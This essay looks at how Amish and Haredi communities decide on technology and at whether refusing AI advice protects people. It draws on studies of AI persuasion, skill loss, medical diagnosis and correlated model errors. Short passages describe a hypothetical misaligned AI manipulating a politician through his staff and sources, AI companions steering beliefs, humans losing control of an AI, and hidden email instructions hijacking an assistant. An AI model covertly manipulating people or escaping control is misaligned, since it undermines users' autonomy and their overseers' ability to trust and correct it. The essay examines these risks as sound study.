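No Amish authority could rule on AI for all Amish people. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* counts 421,200 Amish people in North America, in 3,285 church districts of roughly 20 to 40 households. Each district sets its own rules, called the Ordnung, and rarely writes them down. According to the historian Steven Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, members review the Ordnung twice a year, before communion, and every baptized man and woman has an equal vote. The leaders are all men. A bishop can't decide for the district, but he controls the agenda, so he can delay a vote on a new device or ignore the device while it spreads.

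Most of the deciding happens between reviews, roughly in this order:

1. A member, often a business owner, tries a device that the Ordnung doesn't mention, or stretches an existing rule.
2. Other members watch what the device does to family and church life, and look at what neighbouring districts allow.
3. After some months or years, the district either lets the practice become customary or asks the member to give it up.
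4. If a baptized member refuses, the church can excommunicate that person, and shunning usually follows.

Members may not accept rides or goods from someone they are shunning, or sit with that person at meals, according to Elizabethtown College's *Church Discipline*. Estrangement from family can last a lifetime, though the church takes back anyone who confesses and reforms. The church can shun only those who have taken the baptismal vow, which most young people take between 18 and 22, according to Elizabethtown College's *Religious Rituals*.

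The Amish judge a device mainly by what it would do to their community and care little about how it works. The communication scholar Lindsay Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, calls them "technology-agnostic" for this reason. Jameson Wetmore, who studies technology and society at Arizona State University, found that they also like technologies that mark them as different from their neighbours, according to the website Peaceful Societies' summary of his 2007 article. The horse and buggy suits both concerns. Buggies all travel at 10 to 12 miles an hour and look much alike, so nobody can use one to show off, and outsiders recognize them at once.

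The sociologist Donald Kraybill, quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way*, describes the Amish as "negotiating with modernity". Many of their compromises allow people to use a technology without owning it. An Amish man may hire a driver but not own a car, which lets him reach a distant hospital without making it easy to spend every evening away from home. The rules are strictest in schools, a little looser in homes, and looser still on building sites far away.

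A community can enforce a rule simply through its choice of power supply. Many Amish workshops run their saws and drills on compressed air from a diesel engine. One minister told Wetmore that "no Amish person has ever figured out how to run a television" that way. Some districts also allow inverters, which turn an engine's output into household current for machines such as cash registers. But an inverter can also power a television. AI presents the same problem, because a chatbot that drafts contracts can also be used for companionship by a lonely teenager.

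### A telephone at the end of the lane

Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, began installing telephones in the early 1900s. Gossip over the lines led to a series of quarrels, and in 1910 the households disconnected their telephones together. The church had concluded that a telephone call removed the gestures, dress and silences that help people understand each other in person. Telephones were also one issue in a church split around that time, and the group that left kept them.

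The churches still wanted members to be able to make necessary calls, so families built shared telephone booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved telephones closer to their workshops. Some Amish shops still advertise a best time to call, such as 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning, when the owner stands beside an outdoor phone. The arrangement keeps most of the telephone's practical value without letting it interrupt family meals. It is also easy to enforce, since anyone can see a neighbour walk to the booth.

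Mobile phones upset this arrangement. Amish builders began using them in the early 1990s on sites without landlines, and many churches tolerated them as a version of the business telephone. The debate changed after 2007, when phones gained fast internet access, because the churches had long prohibited the internet along with television.

Ems found construction crews using "black-box phones" in a settlement that sent about 100 crews out to work every day. A black-box phone is an ordinary desk telephone with an adapter that connects it to the mobile network. The crew plugs it into a vehicle's cigarette lighter and shares it. It can't send texts or open websites, and it is too bulky to hide. Nolt reports that some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania chose a similar commercial device, and that members there gave up their mobile phones in return.

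Other districts have had less success. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones against their church's rules, including a minister with a smartphone and a Facebook account. Ems sees this as adaptation, worked out in conversation with family and church, rather than hypocrisy. A less generous explanation is that nobody could catch them. Peaceful Societies (2007) noted that the bishops disapproved of mobile phones but did not know who owned them. The blog Computational Complexity (2007) argued that the real issue was the arrival of technologies a person could use without the community's permission. In 2014, an Amish businessman similarly told young people in Lancaster that people can't make consistently good choices alone, and that an internet phone hides their choices from others who might help.

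### Chatbots in Holmes County

Holmes County, Ohio, has the highest concentration of Amish people of any American county. The journalist Erik German reported in *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), an article for New York Magazine, that some of them use chatbots. The title overstates his findings. German describes "one clan of early adopters", the Wengerds, who include a minister, his wife and several of his cousins.

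The Wengerds mostly use AI for business, to draft emails and contracts, make spreadsheets and track production. Dupré reports in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in a metal-fabrication company, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. The family's church bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, e-bikes, solar electricity and filtered internet access. None of the people German interviewed used a smartphone, and they did nearly all their computing at work. John Wengerd, who is 19, told German that he couldn't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions because at home he was riding a horse or feeding chickens.

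Very few of their neighbours have joined them. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* cites estimates by Marcus Yoder, a local historian, that fewer than half of the county's Amish are online and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000 people, that means fewer than 2,000, or one in 20. Yoder's figures are not survey results, and they include people who tried a chatbot only once.

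The limits are already under some strain. Lewis Wengerd, 21, needed to research an excavator for his employer and had no computer nearby, so he used his flip phone to call 1-800-CHATGPT, which connects callers to a voice version of the chatbot. His church's ban on smartphones didn't prevent this, because it covers the device and not the chatbot, which OpenAI had made available on other phones. Daniel Wengerd, the minister, had ChatGPT help him write a Valentine's note to his wife. She found the note funny and touching, but his use of ChatGPT also shows how easily a business tool can move into family life.

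This looks like the trial stage of an Amish decision, in which a few business owners experiment and everyone else watches. The churches can learn little from the Wengerds' success with contracts about what would happen if Amish teenagers began calling the same number for companionship.

### Kosher phones and the fast against AI

Haredi communities rely on leading rabbis, rather than a vote, to set standards. Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* reports that about 40,000 men filled the New York Mets' stadium in May 2012 to hear rabbis condemn the internet. Ayala Fader, who has written a book on technology in Haredi life, told Keene that the leaders originally wanted a total ban but accepted filters when they realized a ban was impossible.

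A kosher phone either has no web browser or filters the internet to a standard that rabbis approve. When an Israeli company introduced a kosher smartphone in 2013, applicants had to explain why they needed one and name a rabbi who approved, according to MB Herald's *The things we say without opening our mouths*. The company's own supervising rabbis then decided whether to trust the applicant.

Schools and matchmakers do much of the enforcing. Many Haredi schools make parents promise to keep unfiltered internet out of the home and can turn away a child whose parents break it. A smartphone can also harm a son's or daughter's marriage prospects, because families ask about each other's habits before they agree to an introduction. Parents may therefore follow the rules to protect their children, even if they would risk their own reputations.

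In Israel, kosher phones have numbers in recognizable ranges, so a school secretary can often tell from a family's phone number whether the phone is kosher. In 2022 the communications minister, Yoaz Hendel, moved to let customers keep a kosher number when switching to an ordinary phone. Rabbis fought the plan, which would have made the numbers useless as a sign of compliance.

Even this enforcement leaves large gaps. The Israel Democracy Institute found that about two-thirds of Haredi adults in Israel used the internet by 2020, up from fewer than a third around 2008. Some people carry two phones, a kosher one for others to see and a smartphone for private use.

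On 4 January 2026, Rabbi Elya Ber Wachtfogel gathered more than a dozen senior rabbis in Lakewood, New Jersey, to discuss AI. They agreed on a communal fast, during which they would warn their followers against AI. They also planned to ban AI texting services or promote phones that block them. These services let people with browserless phones exchange texts with a chatbot, so they bypass the kosher phone's restrictions much as 1-800-CHATGPT bypasses the Amish ban on smartphones.

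The rabbis had social and religious reasons. One who attended told Keene that people who get used to a chatbot agreeing with them will cope badly with friction at home. Another leader objected to using AI to prepare a talk on the Torah, because the effort of study is holy in itself. Making chatbots more accurate wouldn't remove that objection, and might make it more tempting to skip the work.

It is much less clear that anyone obeyed. When Keene's article appeared, nobody had publicly announced a date for the fast, and Keene was not sure it would take place. Keene calls the internet the "economic lifeblood" of these communities, because online trade suits men who want anonymity and women who want to work from home. Haredi leaders themselves expected AI to become an unavoidable part of that business. A tour guide who knows New York's Hasidic neighbourhoods well had recently seen an AI seminar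 advertised in a Hasidic newspaper. A filter that allows business use, as in 2012, seems more likely than a ban.

### Children, mutual aid and the law

Amish couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as adults. Every two parents therefore add about 5 × 0.85 = 4.25 members to the next generation. Ignoring early deaths and people who never marry, the churches could lose 60% of their children and still hold steady, since 5 × 0.4 = 2. Haredi families in Israel are even larger, with more than six children per woman. A secular group with the American average of about 1.6 children would have only 1.36 members in the next generation for every two parents, even if it kept 85% of its children. It would shrink by about a third each generation unless it recruited outsiders.

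The Amish population has been doubling about every 20 years, although at the most recent year's growth rate of 2.5% it would take about 28 years to double. Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* recounts that in 2017 the psychologist Charles Jantzi asked whether social media might be a "fatal error" for Amish life, and leaned towards thinking it was. Retention was still high in 2026, but people who have had smartphones since childhood are only now deciding whether to be baptized, so it is too early to dismiss Jantzi's worry.

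Members also have practical reasons to stay. Amish neighbours rebuild one another's barns and share large hospital bills, and a person who leaves loses this insurance and most of their friends. Haredi communities run interest-free loan funds and volunteer ambulance services. Such help makes it easier for members to keep rules that lose them money. A shop owner who loses business by staying offline, for example, can count on others in a bad year.

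American law makes some exceptions that help the Amish live this way. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not make Amish parents send their children to school beyond the eighth grade, at about age 14. Justice William Douglas partly dissented because the case could limit children's futures and only one of the children had told the courts her own wishes. Congress had already exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security taxes in 1965, provided they gave up the benefits and their church looked after its dependants. In 1982 the Supreme Court refused to extend the exemption to an Amish employer's payments for his workers, but Congress later extended it to employers and workers who both belong to a qualifying sect.

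A new community founded to avoid AI could use little of this legal protection. The Social Security exemption covers only religious sects that have existed continuously since the end of 1950. In Yoder, the court relied on three centuries of Amish practice and wrote that a personal philosophy like Henry David Thoreau's would not have received the same protection.

A public office can also put older communities at a disadvantage by changing its software. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Mille Lacs County in Minnesota replaced its paper building permits with an electronic form. Hallowell (2026), in *First Liberty*, reports that some Amish residents built without permits, and that one man went to jail over a house he had lived in for about five years. The county later brought back a paper form and charged $50 extra for it. This account comes from the lawyer for two Amish congregations. He also complained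 that the county imposes modern building requirements that conflict with Amish beliefs, so a paper form alone would not end the dispute.

### What they need from outsiders

Selective adoption doesn't make a community self-sufficient. Large Amish families have run short of farmland, which has pushed many young people into business, according to Peaceful Societies' *Amish Adopt, but Question, Modern Technology* (2017). Kraybill has linked this shift to faster adoption, since businesses create problems that technology can often solve. Michigan Public (2013) described an Amish deli owner who kept his accounts with paper and pencil but said he would love accounting software.

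Customers therefore partly determine how long the Amish can go without a technology. Ems met a furniture maker whose buyers had moved their orders online. He kept their business by using a service that turns emails into faxes and back, which is slow but keeps the internet out of his office. Allen Hoover, a horse-and-buggy Mennonite, has sold computers without internet, sound or photographs since 2005. Some Plain people, as the Amish and similar Mennonites call themselves, think his machines do too much, and others think they do too little. "It has not made me a popular person," he told The Philadelphia Inquirer in *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026). If buyers start to expect instant AI-written price quotes, these workarounds will have to become faster or the businesses will lose orders.

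These communities depend even more deeply on outsiders for medicine and defence. The Amish use modern hospitals but train almost no doctors, because their schooling ends at 14. They are also pacifists and rely on others to defend the country. In Israel, most Haredi men long avoided military service by studying full-time. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that the state had to draft them. Both communities can refuse a great deal because the surrounding society supplies what they don't produce.

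### What dissenters pay

Strict collective rules are hardest on members who disagree with their leaders. Ems, who admires much of the Amish approach, notes that children get little formal education, that gender roles are rigid and that shunning can be devastating. Someone who leaves at 25 with an eighth-grade education may have to find a job, a home and new friends all at once. Haredi parents who leave can also lose custody, because a court may prefer to keep the children's religious upbringing unchanged.

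The community pressure that keeps smartphones out of homes can also silence victims of abuse. *As multiple sex abuse cases hit Amish country, women urge leaders* (Smith, 2026) reports that two girls whose abuser was sentenced to prison in Ohio in July 2026 told the court that their Amish community had rejected them for telling the truth. In Lancaster County, a prosecutor said that some victims withdrew their accusations after members of the Plain community stared them down at a hearing. In September, an Ohio sheriff's office arrested a bishop for allegedly failing to report suspected abuse.

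These cases don't show that limits on technology cause abuse, which occurs in every kind of community. But a victim without a private phone, an outside friend or much schooling has fewer ways to get help. Amish women in Ohio have begun to demand change at public meetings. Mark Hochstetler, a member of an Amish team that has responded to abuse there since 2016, told Smith that the team often arranges for victims to see counsellors, who must by law report abuse. He opposes requiring the team to always call the police because he fears that fewer people would then ask for help. Any community that copied Amish discipline to keep AI out would need to let members complain to someone other than the people who enforce the rules.

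### Did their refusal change anything for other people?

The Amish did not slow the spread of the car, the telephone or the electricity grid. They make up about one in 900 people in the United States and Canada, too few for the loss of their business to matter, and they seldom try to govern anyone else. Researchers at Elizabethtown College found that Amish voter turnout in Lancaster County fell in 2024 (WHP 580, *Measuring the Amish Vote in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, 2024*, 2026).

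Communities that adopt technology selectively have changed the products made for them. The black-box phone, Hoover's computers and the kosher phone exist because communities with firm rules offered manufacturers a dependable group of buyers. Israeli phone companies adapted their services to Haredi standards and went on selling smartphones to everyone else. These communities had a large effect on what their own members used and almost none on how the technology developed.

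Such communities may have more influence as an example. *The Amish approach to AI* (Berkman Klein Center, 2024) reports that Ethan Zuckerman, a scholar of digital media, has called for an "Amish-inspired conversation" about whether the changes AI brings are worth the drawbacks. Ems would like outsiders to learn from Amish decisions about technology but doubts that they could copy the whole system. Outsiders would have the discussion without the baptismal vow, the shared faith or the threat of exclusion.

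### School bans and other secular attempts

Some parents coordinate without a church. In the American campaign Wait Until 8th, parents pledge not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect only when ten families in the child's grade have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. Nobody can punish a family that breaks the pledge, though, so the campaign depends on parents who already agree.

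School districts can impose rules on more people. In September 2026 the two largest US districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, and the Los Angeles moratorium applies to all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). Like the Amish, both districts set their strictest limits where children learn.

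The districts have much weaker means of enforcement than a Haredi school. They can block chatbots on school computers and have pupils write essays in class. They can't refuse to teach a child whose parents allow ChatGPT at home, and pupils can still use it for homework. The bans are therefore most likely to protect work that children do in front of a teacher. They also let schools compare themselves with others that use AI, much as the Amish watch their neighbours. New York could measure its pupils' progress against that of pupils in similar cities that allow AI, and base its next rule on the results.

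### Whether judgement can keep pace

Amish districts are deliberately slow to judge new technology. A district that reviewed its rules every spring and autumn would have done so four times between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the launch of a ChatGPT telephone number in December 2024. In that time the question changed from whether members should use a website to whether they should talk to a chatbot on a phone the church had already approved.

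In *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country*, written for Front Porch Republic after the pope's encyclical on AI, the historian Dixie Dillon Lane argues that nobody can assess every new AI product in time. Lane proposes deciding on whole categories of technology first and discussing exceptions afterwards. The Amish did this when they prohibited car ownership, and could then take their time deciding when members might ride in cars. A school could likewise start by banning AI from the classroom and then allow exceptions such as a reading aid for a blind pupil.

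This proposal's weakness is that AI doesn't fit in one category. Churches were able to replace mobile phones with wireless desk phones because they could separate calls from the internet. A chatbot can serve as an encyclopedia, a secretary, a tutor and a companion, and any of these functions may be added to a product that a community already allows. A rule against a device is easy to check but also easy to get round, as the flip phones in Ohio and New Jersey showed. Banning a use instead, such as letting a machine take the place of a friend, would still apply when the product changed, but neighbours would find it very hard to tell whether anyone was breaking the ban.

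Watching first and deciding later also works only for harm that appears soon and can be undone. Lancaster's telephones caused quarrels within a few years, and the households could disconnect them. If chatbots weaken children's ability to think for themselves, a church might need a decade to notice, and by then the children would be adults. A community can't use a trial to test for a catastrophe that begins in someone else's laboratory.

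## Whether refusing AI advice protects the people who refuse

A person who never asks a chatbot for advice can't follow its bad advice, but can still lose a job to AI or catch a virus that someone designed with its help. Abstaining protects people much better from harms that come through their own use of AI, such as losing a skill they stop practising, than from harms that come through other people's use.

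### Manipulation in conversation

The largest experiment on AI persuasion suggests that people who refuse AI advice avoid a real influence on their political views. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Across conditions, they moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

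A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original effect, so a ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four points.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the information became less reliable as the models became more persuasive. When its instructions stressed facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and got roughly 30% of them wrong, compared with 16% on average. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since ordering a model to invent facts did not make it more convincing. Tailoring the argument to the individual made the models less than half a point more persuasive.

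AI can now outdo skilled human persuaders too, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points further. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers both limited it to human writing speed and length and compared it with debaters who had since trained against it.

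People also act on what AI tells them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause.

Knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade you may not help much. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored product even though the researchers had labelled it and warned them that the chatbot would promote certain items. A person who doesn't consult the chatbot is safer from this persuasion than one who relies on the warning.

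But researchers in these experiments paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used as a normal assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unaltered chatbot and had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

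The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit that measures a change against how widely people's views vary. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income, these effects would equal about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Four in ten users in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the argument, because they seldom talked about anything that led to it. This group also rated the chatbot as more biased than other users did, and were less willing to keep using it.

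A person who gives up ordinary chatbot use therefore seems to avoid little political manipulation at present. This could change if a company trained a model to persuade, since Velez and colleagues altered only the chatbot's instructions and deliberately kept them restrained. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend with an assistant. Moral views might be easier to influence than views on basic income. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that lasted 14 days, although conformity to other people's views usually fades in about three days.

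Sceptics also doubt that persuasion is the main political danger. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to shift election results significantly in the near future but could steadily erode trust in institutions. If so, refusing AI advice protects people even less, because those who refuse depend on the same courts, newspapers and elections as everyone else.

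### The price of isolation

A stronger defence is isolation, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that people with trustworthy AI can copy whatever an AI with bad aims does to gain influence, and so keep their share of control over the future. Persuasion may be an exception, because an argument can change what people want. Isolation prevents this, since a manipulator can't persuade someone it can't reach. But people may not accept isolation, because it could mean giving up open debate, unfiltered news and most contact with strangers.

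*Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), an essay by the safety researcher Beth Barnes, argues that persuasive AI would help an ideology keep its members and pass its beliefs to their children unchanged. The ideologies that spread most aggressively would then grow fastest. People who feared that a rival group's AI would manipulate them or their children would refuse any material that didn't match their own beliefs. In the extreme case, society would split into isolated groups that could no longer reason or cooperate with one another, even over a technology that threatened them all.

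One reason for doubt, according to Barnes, is that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate through brief contact with someone they have no reason to trust. Another is that most political campaigning has had small effects. Barnes was more concerned about long relationships, in which an AI companion might influence a person as much as an opinionated spouse does. Barnes put the chance that such companions would arrive well before AI that can plan over long periods at 30%, but called the estimate "very made-up". Barnes rated the whole threat at about a tenth of the danger from AI systems that seek power for themselves.

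The sealed groups in this warning would still rely on AI. Each would refuse everyone else's AI and trust its own to decide what members saw, which would leave them more exposed to manipulation by whoever ran it. The Amish avoid that danger because neighbours, rather than a machine, decide what to let in. But any isolated group, with or without AI, shuts out people who could point out its mistakes. The consequences can be serious, as they were for abuse victims in Amish communities who struggled to reach outside help.

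### Influence that arrives second-hand

Most people who refuse AI still hear from people who use it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a shopper who asks AI about groceries, hears the same AI-influenced ideas from friends, and settles into habits much like everyone else's. Someone who never asked the AI could still pick up those ideas from the friends. If each friend who used AI passed on a tenth of their change of opinion, and the effects simply added up, a refuser with ten such friends would change as much as a user. Nobody has measured the real proportion, which may be much smaller.

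Officials face a more serious version of this problem. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician whose AI tries to discredit a trusted adviser. The AI accuses the adviser directly, but the politician also hears from the chief of staff that the adviser has been absent, reads a critical report from a think tank and receives angry emails from constituents. These sources seem independent, but the same AI influenced them all. A politician who refused to use AI would avoid only the AI's direct accusation. The scenario assumes a hostile system much more capable than today's, but staff already use AI to summarize bills and prepare for debates.

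The same thing can happen to the public through AI guidance, meaning advice, recommendations or decisions from an AI system that institutions expect people to follow. For instance, a patient receives AI guidance without opening a chatbot if their clinic orders tests on an AI system's recommendation.

Some refusers will also talk to AI without knowing it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Someone who refuses to use chatbots but answers messages from strangers may be more exposed than someone who uses a chatbot only for recipes.

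### Skills that fade or never form

In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) argue that persuasion and reliance on AI are likely to make each other worse. People who leave more of their thinking to AI get less practice at judging its advice. Refusal should protect people better against losing this skill than against second-hand influence, because people don't lose a skill when their friends stop practicing it.

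The best-known study of skill loss in doctors comes from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced it and others in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

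The doctors were experienced, which makes the fall more worrying. But the researchers did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The study also couldn't show whether the skill would return with practice. Randomized trials have generally found that doctors detect more growths while using this kind of AI. A doctor who refused it might keep more of their skill but still miss growths the AI would have caught.

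Evidence from students is stronger because researchers can assign them to groups. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than pupils who practised without AI. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot users scored 17% lower than the pupils who had practised without it. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help and held back the answers, and did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

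This experiment covered only a few lessons, and it showed pupils failing to learn something new, not losing an ability they already had. A smaller trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect in adults. Among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library, those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one.

Evidence about thinking in general is weaker. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Gerlich that found worse critical thinking among people who often used AI tools. But people who already found critical thinking difficult may have used AI more. The overview concludes that controlled, long-term studies are still needed to establish what conversational AI contributes.

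Abstaining is therefore a reliable way to keep a skill, but the Turkish results suggest it isn't the only way. Pupils did badly when the chatbot did the work for them, but the version that made them do the work themselves caused little or no harm.

### What a patient gives up

Refusing good advice also leaves people worse off, and the clearest evidence is from medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The company's summary, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, describes how the system and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time and the doctors, who could consult reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

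If those results held in a hospital, 100 patients with very hard cases who refused the AI would get 47 fewer correct diagnoses. Fewer than 47 would end up in worse health, because a correct diagnosis doesn't always lead to a cure. If it did half the time, about 23 would be worse off for having refused. Most illnesses are much easier to identify, and someone with a cold would lose nothing by refusing.

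A simulation also leaves out much of real diagnosis. Simulated patients answer from a case file, while real ones may forget a symptom or be too embarrassed to mention it. The simulation also excludes help that doctors normally have, such as seeing how a patient walks into the room or, for a generalist who is stuck, calling a specialist. Published cases nearly always end in a diagnosis, so they can't be used to measure how often the AI would alarm people who have nothing seriously wrong with them.

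Ordinary people can also get poor results from a model that does well on its own. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and where to seek help. The AI models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full description. People who consulted the same models identified one in less than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Participants often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models dated from 2024, and users may get better questions from newer ones.

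Patients who avoid consulting a chatbot at home may therefore lose little, though the gap is probably narrowing. Those who turn down a doctor for using AI could lose much more, especially when earlier doctors have failed to find the cause of their symptoms.

### Shared error and the value of a second opinion

Even an excellent adviser creates a new danger when everyone consults it. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 5% of the time, and an unaided expert does so 20% of the time. An expert who refuses the model will make four times as many mistakes as one who follows it. But if nine unaided experts judge independently and take a vote, the majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time. If all nine follow the model, they will all make the same mistakes, and their vote will be wrong 5% of the time.

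Using a different company's model may not solve the problem. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that such systems could create "monocultures" of knowledge, which favour particular ways of framing problems and weighing evidence. Nearly everyone would then miss whatever those methods missed.

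In these circumstances abstainers can be more useful to other people than to themselves. A hospital could re-examine every case on which the same model and a single unaided expert disagree. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 23% of cases. Most of these disagreements will come from the expert's mistakes, but the checks will also catch four out of five of the model's errors. If every re-examination finds the truth, the overall error rate falls from 5% to 1%. This takes a lot of extra work, which may be worthwhile for cancer scans but probably is not for routine paperwork.

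One dissenter can also make it easier for others to speak up. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time, but when one actor gave the right answer, that rate fell by roughly three-quarters. Nobody has shown that someone who refuses AI advice on a medical or government panel would have the same effect, but the other members would at least see that disagreement was possible.

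An abstainer's judgement is only useful if it is competent and independent of AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether an AI-free baseline of human behaviour still exists. A doctor who uses no AI but learns from AI-written summaries may repeat a model's error and seem to confirm it independently. Refusing AI also doesn't give people expertise, so someone without medical training still can't check a diagnosis.

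Too few experts may choose to abstain, because they suffer the consequences of their extra mistakes while others get much of the benefit of their abstaining. A hospital could address this by paying some doctors to read scans unaided, or by having every doctor do so one day a week. That would also preserve the skill that seems to have declined in Poland.

### Harms that don't depend on one's own use

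A worker's refusal to use AI doesn't stop an employer or client from replacing them with it. A translator who refuses AI still loses commissions when publishers switch to machine translation, and may also have to compete with translators who work faster because they use AI. Hollywood's writers needed a contract to limit the studios' use of AI, because individual writers could not have limited it by refusing to use AI themselves.

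Refusal gives slightly more protection against cyberattacks. An AI assistant that can read a person's email may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message, and someone without an assistant avoids that risk. But criminals can also attack the bank or hospital that holds the person's records. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which did not involve AI, led England's National Health Service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, including those of patients who had never owned a computer. A fraudster who uses AI to imitate a grandchild's voice can also call any telephone, including one in an Amish telephone booth.

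A disease engineered with AI's help would spread among people whether or not they used chatbots. Physical isolation can work. American Samoa kept out ships during the 1918 influenza pandemic and recorded no deaths from the disease, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship land and lost more than a fifth of its people. Living apart culturally is much weaker protection. Rachel Stein and colleagues used newspaper obituaries to study deaths among the Amish and Mennonites in 2020, and found a rise during Covid-19 similar to the national one. These communities limited their technology but still met for worship and did business with outsiders.

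Refusers would be most exposed if humans lost control of an AI system. The system could then threaten people through the economy, weapons or infrastructure, whether or not they had ever talked to it. Christiano's isolation, which defends against arguments, would not protect them from force. Refusal matters in this case only when it comes from people with authority over the system, such as an official who won't accept an AI's assurance that it is safe.

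#### Isolated groups after a catastrophe

Refusers might still improve humanity's chances of recovering from a disaster they couldn't prevent. People who farm with horses and keep accounts on paper would be valuable neighbours if the electricity grid and computer networks failed for months.

However, the groups that refuse technology today are poorly placed to survive alone. The Amish still need outside fuel and hospitals, and most live within easy reach of large towns. Nick Beckstead, who studied refuges in 2015, concluded that building new ones would help in only a narrow range of disasters. Enough people would survive milder disasters without them, and the very worst might reach the refuges too. Remote communities and submarine crews already serve as refuges of a kind. Refusers' practical skills would probably be most useful after a disaster that destroyed networks but left people, farmland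 and some fuel.

### Full refusal or limited use

Limited use can give similar protection against most of the dangers that refusal reduces, and people give up less. A doctor can write down a diagnosis before looking at the AI's, which keeps the doctor in practice and makes disagreements visible. A student can ask for hints but not solutions. Someone who worries about political manipulation can use a chatbot for travel plans and learn about elections elsewhere. Most users would lose little by doing this, since requests for voting recommendations made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

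Checking an AI's claims takes more work. At two minutes each, verifying all 22 claims from one of the most persuasive conversations in the 2025 experiment would take 44 minutes. But if 30% of the claims are false, a person who checks five at random has about an 83% chance of finding at least one error, which would be good reason to distrust the rest. These checks won't reveal when an argument uses true but carefully selected facts. To notice that, the person needs to hear the opposing case from somebody who didn't get it from the same model.

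Users can also share the work of checking chatbots for hidden persuasion. Velez and colleagues point out that such persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so independent auditors could look for it by asking the same questions repeatedly. These audits would also protect people who refuse AI advice, because their friends would hear less propaganda.

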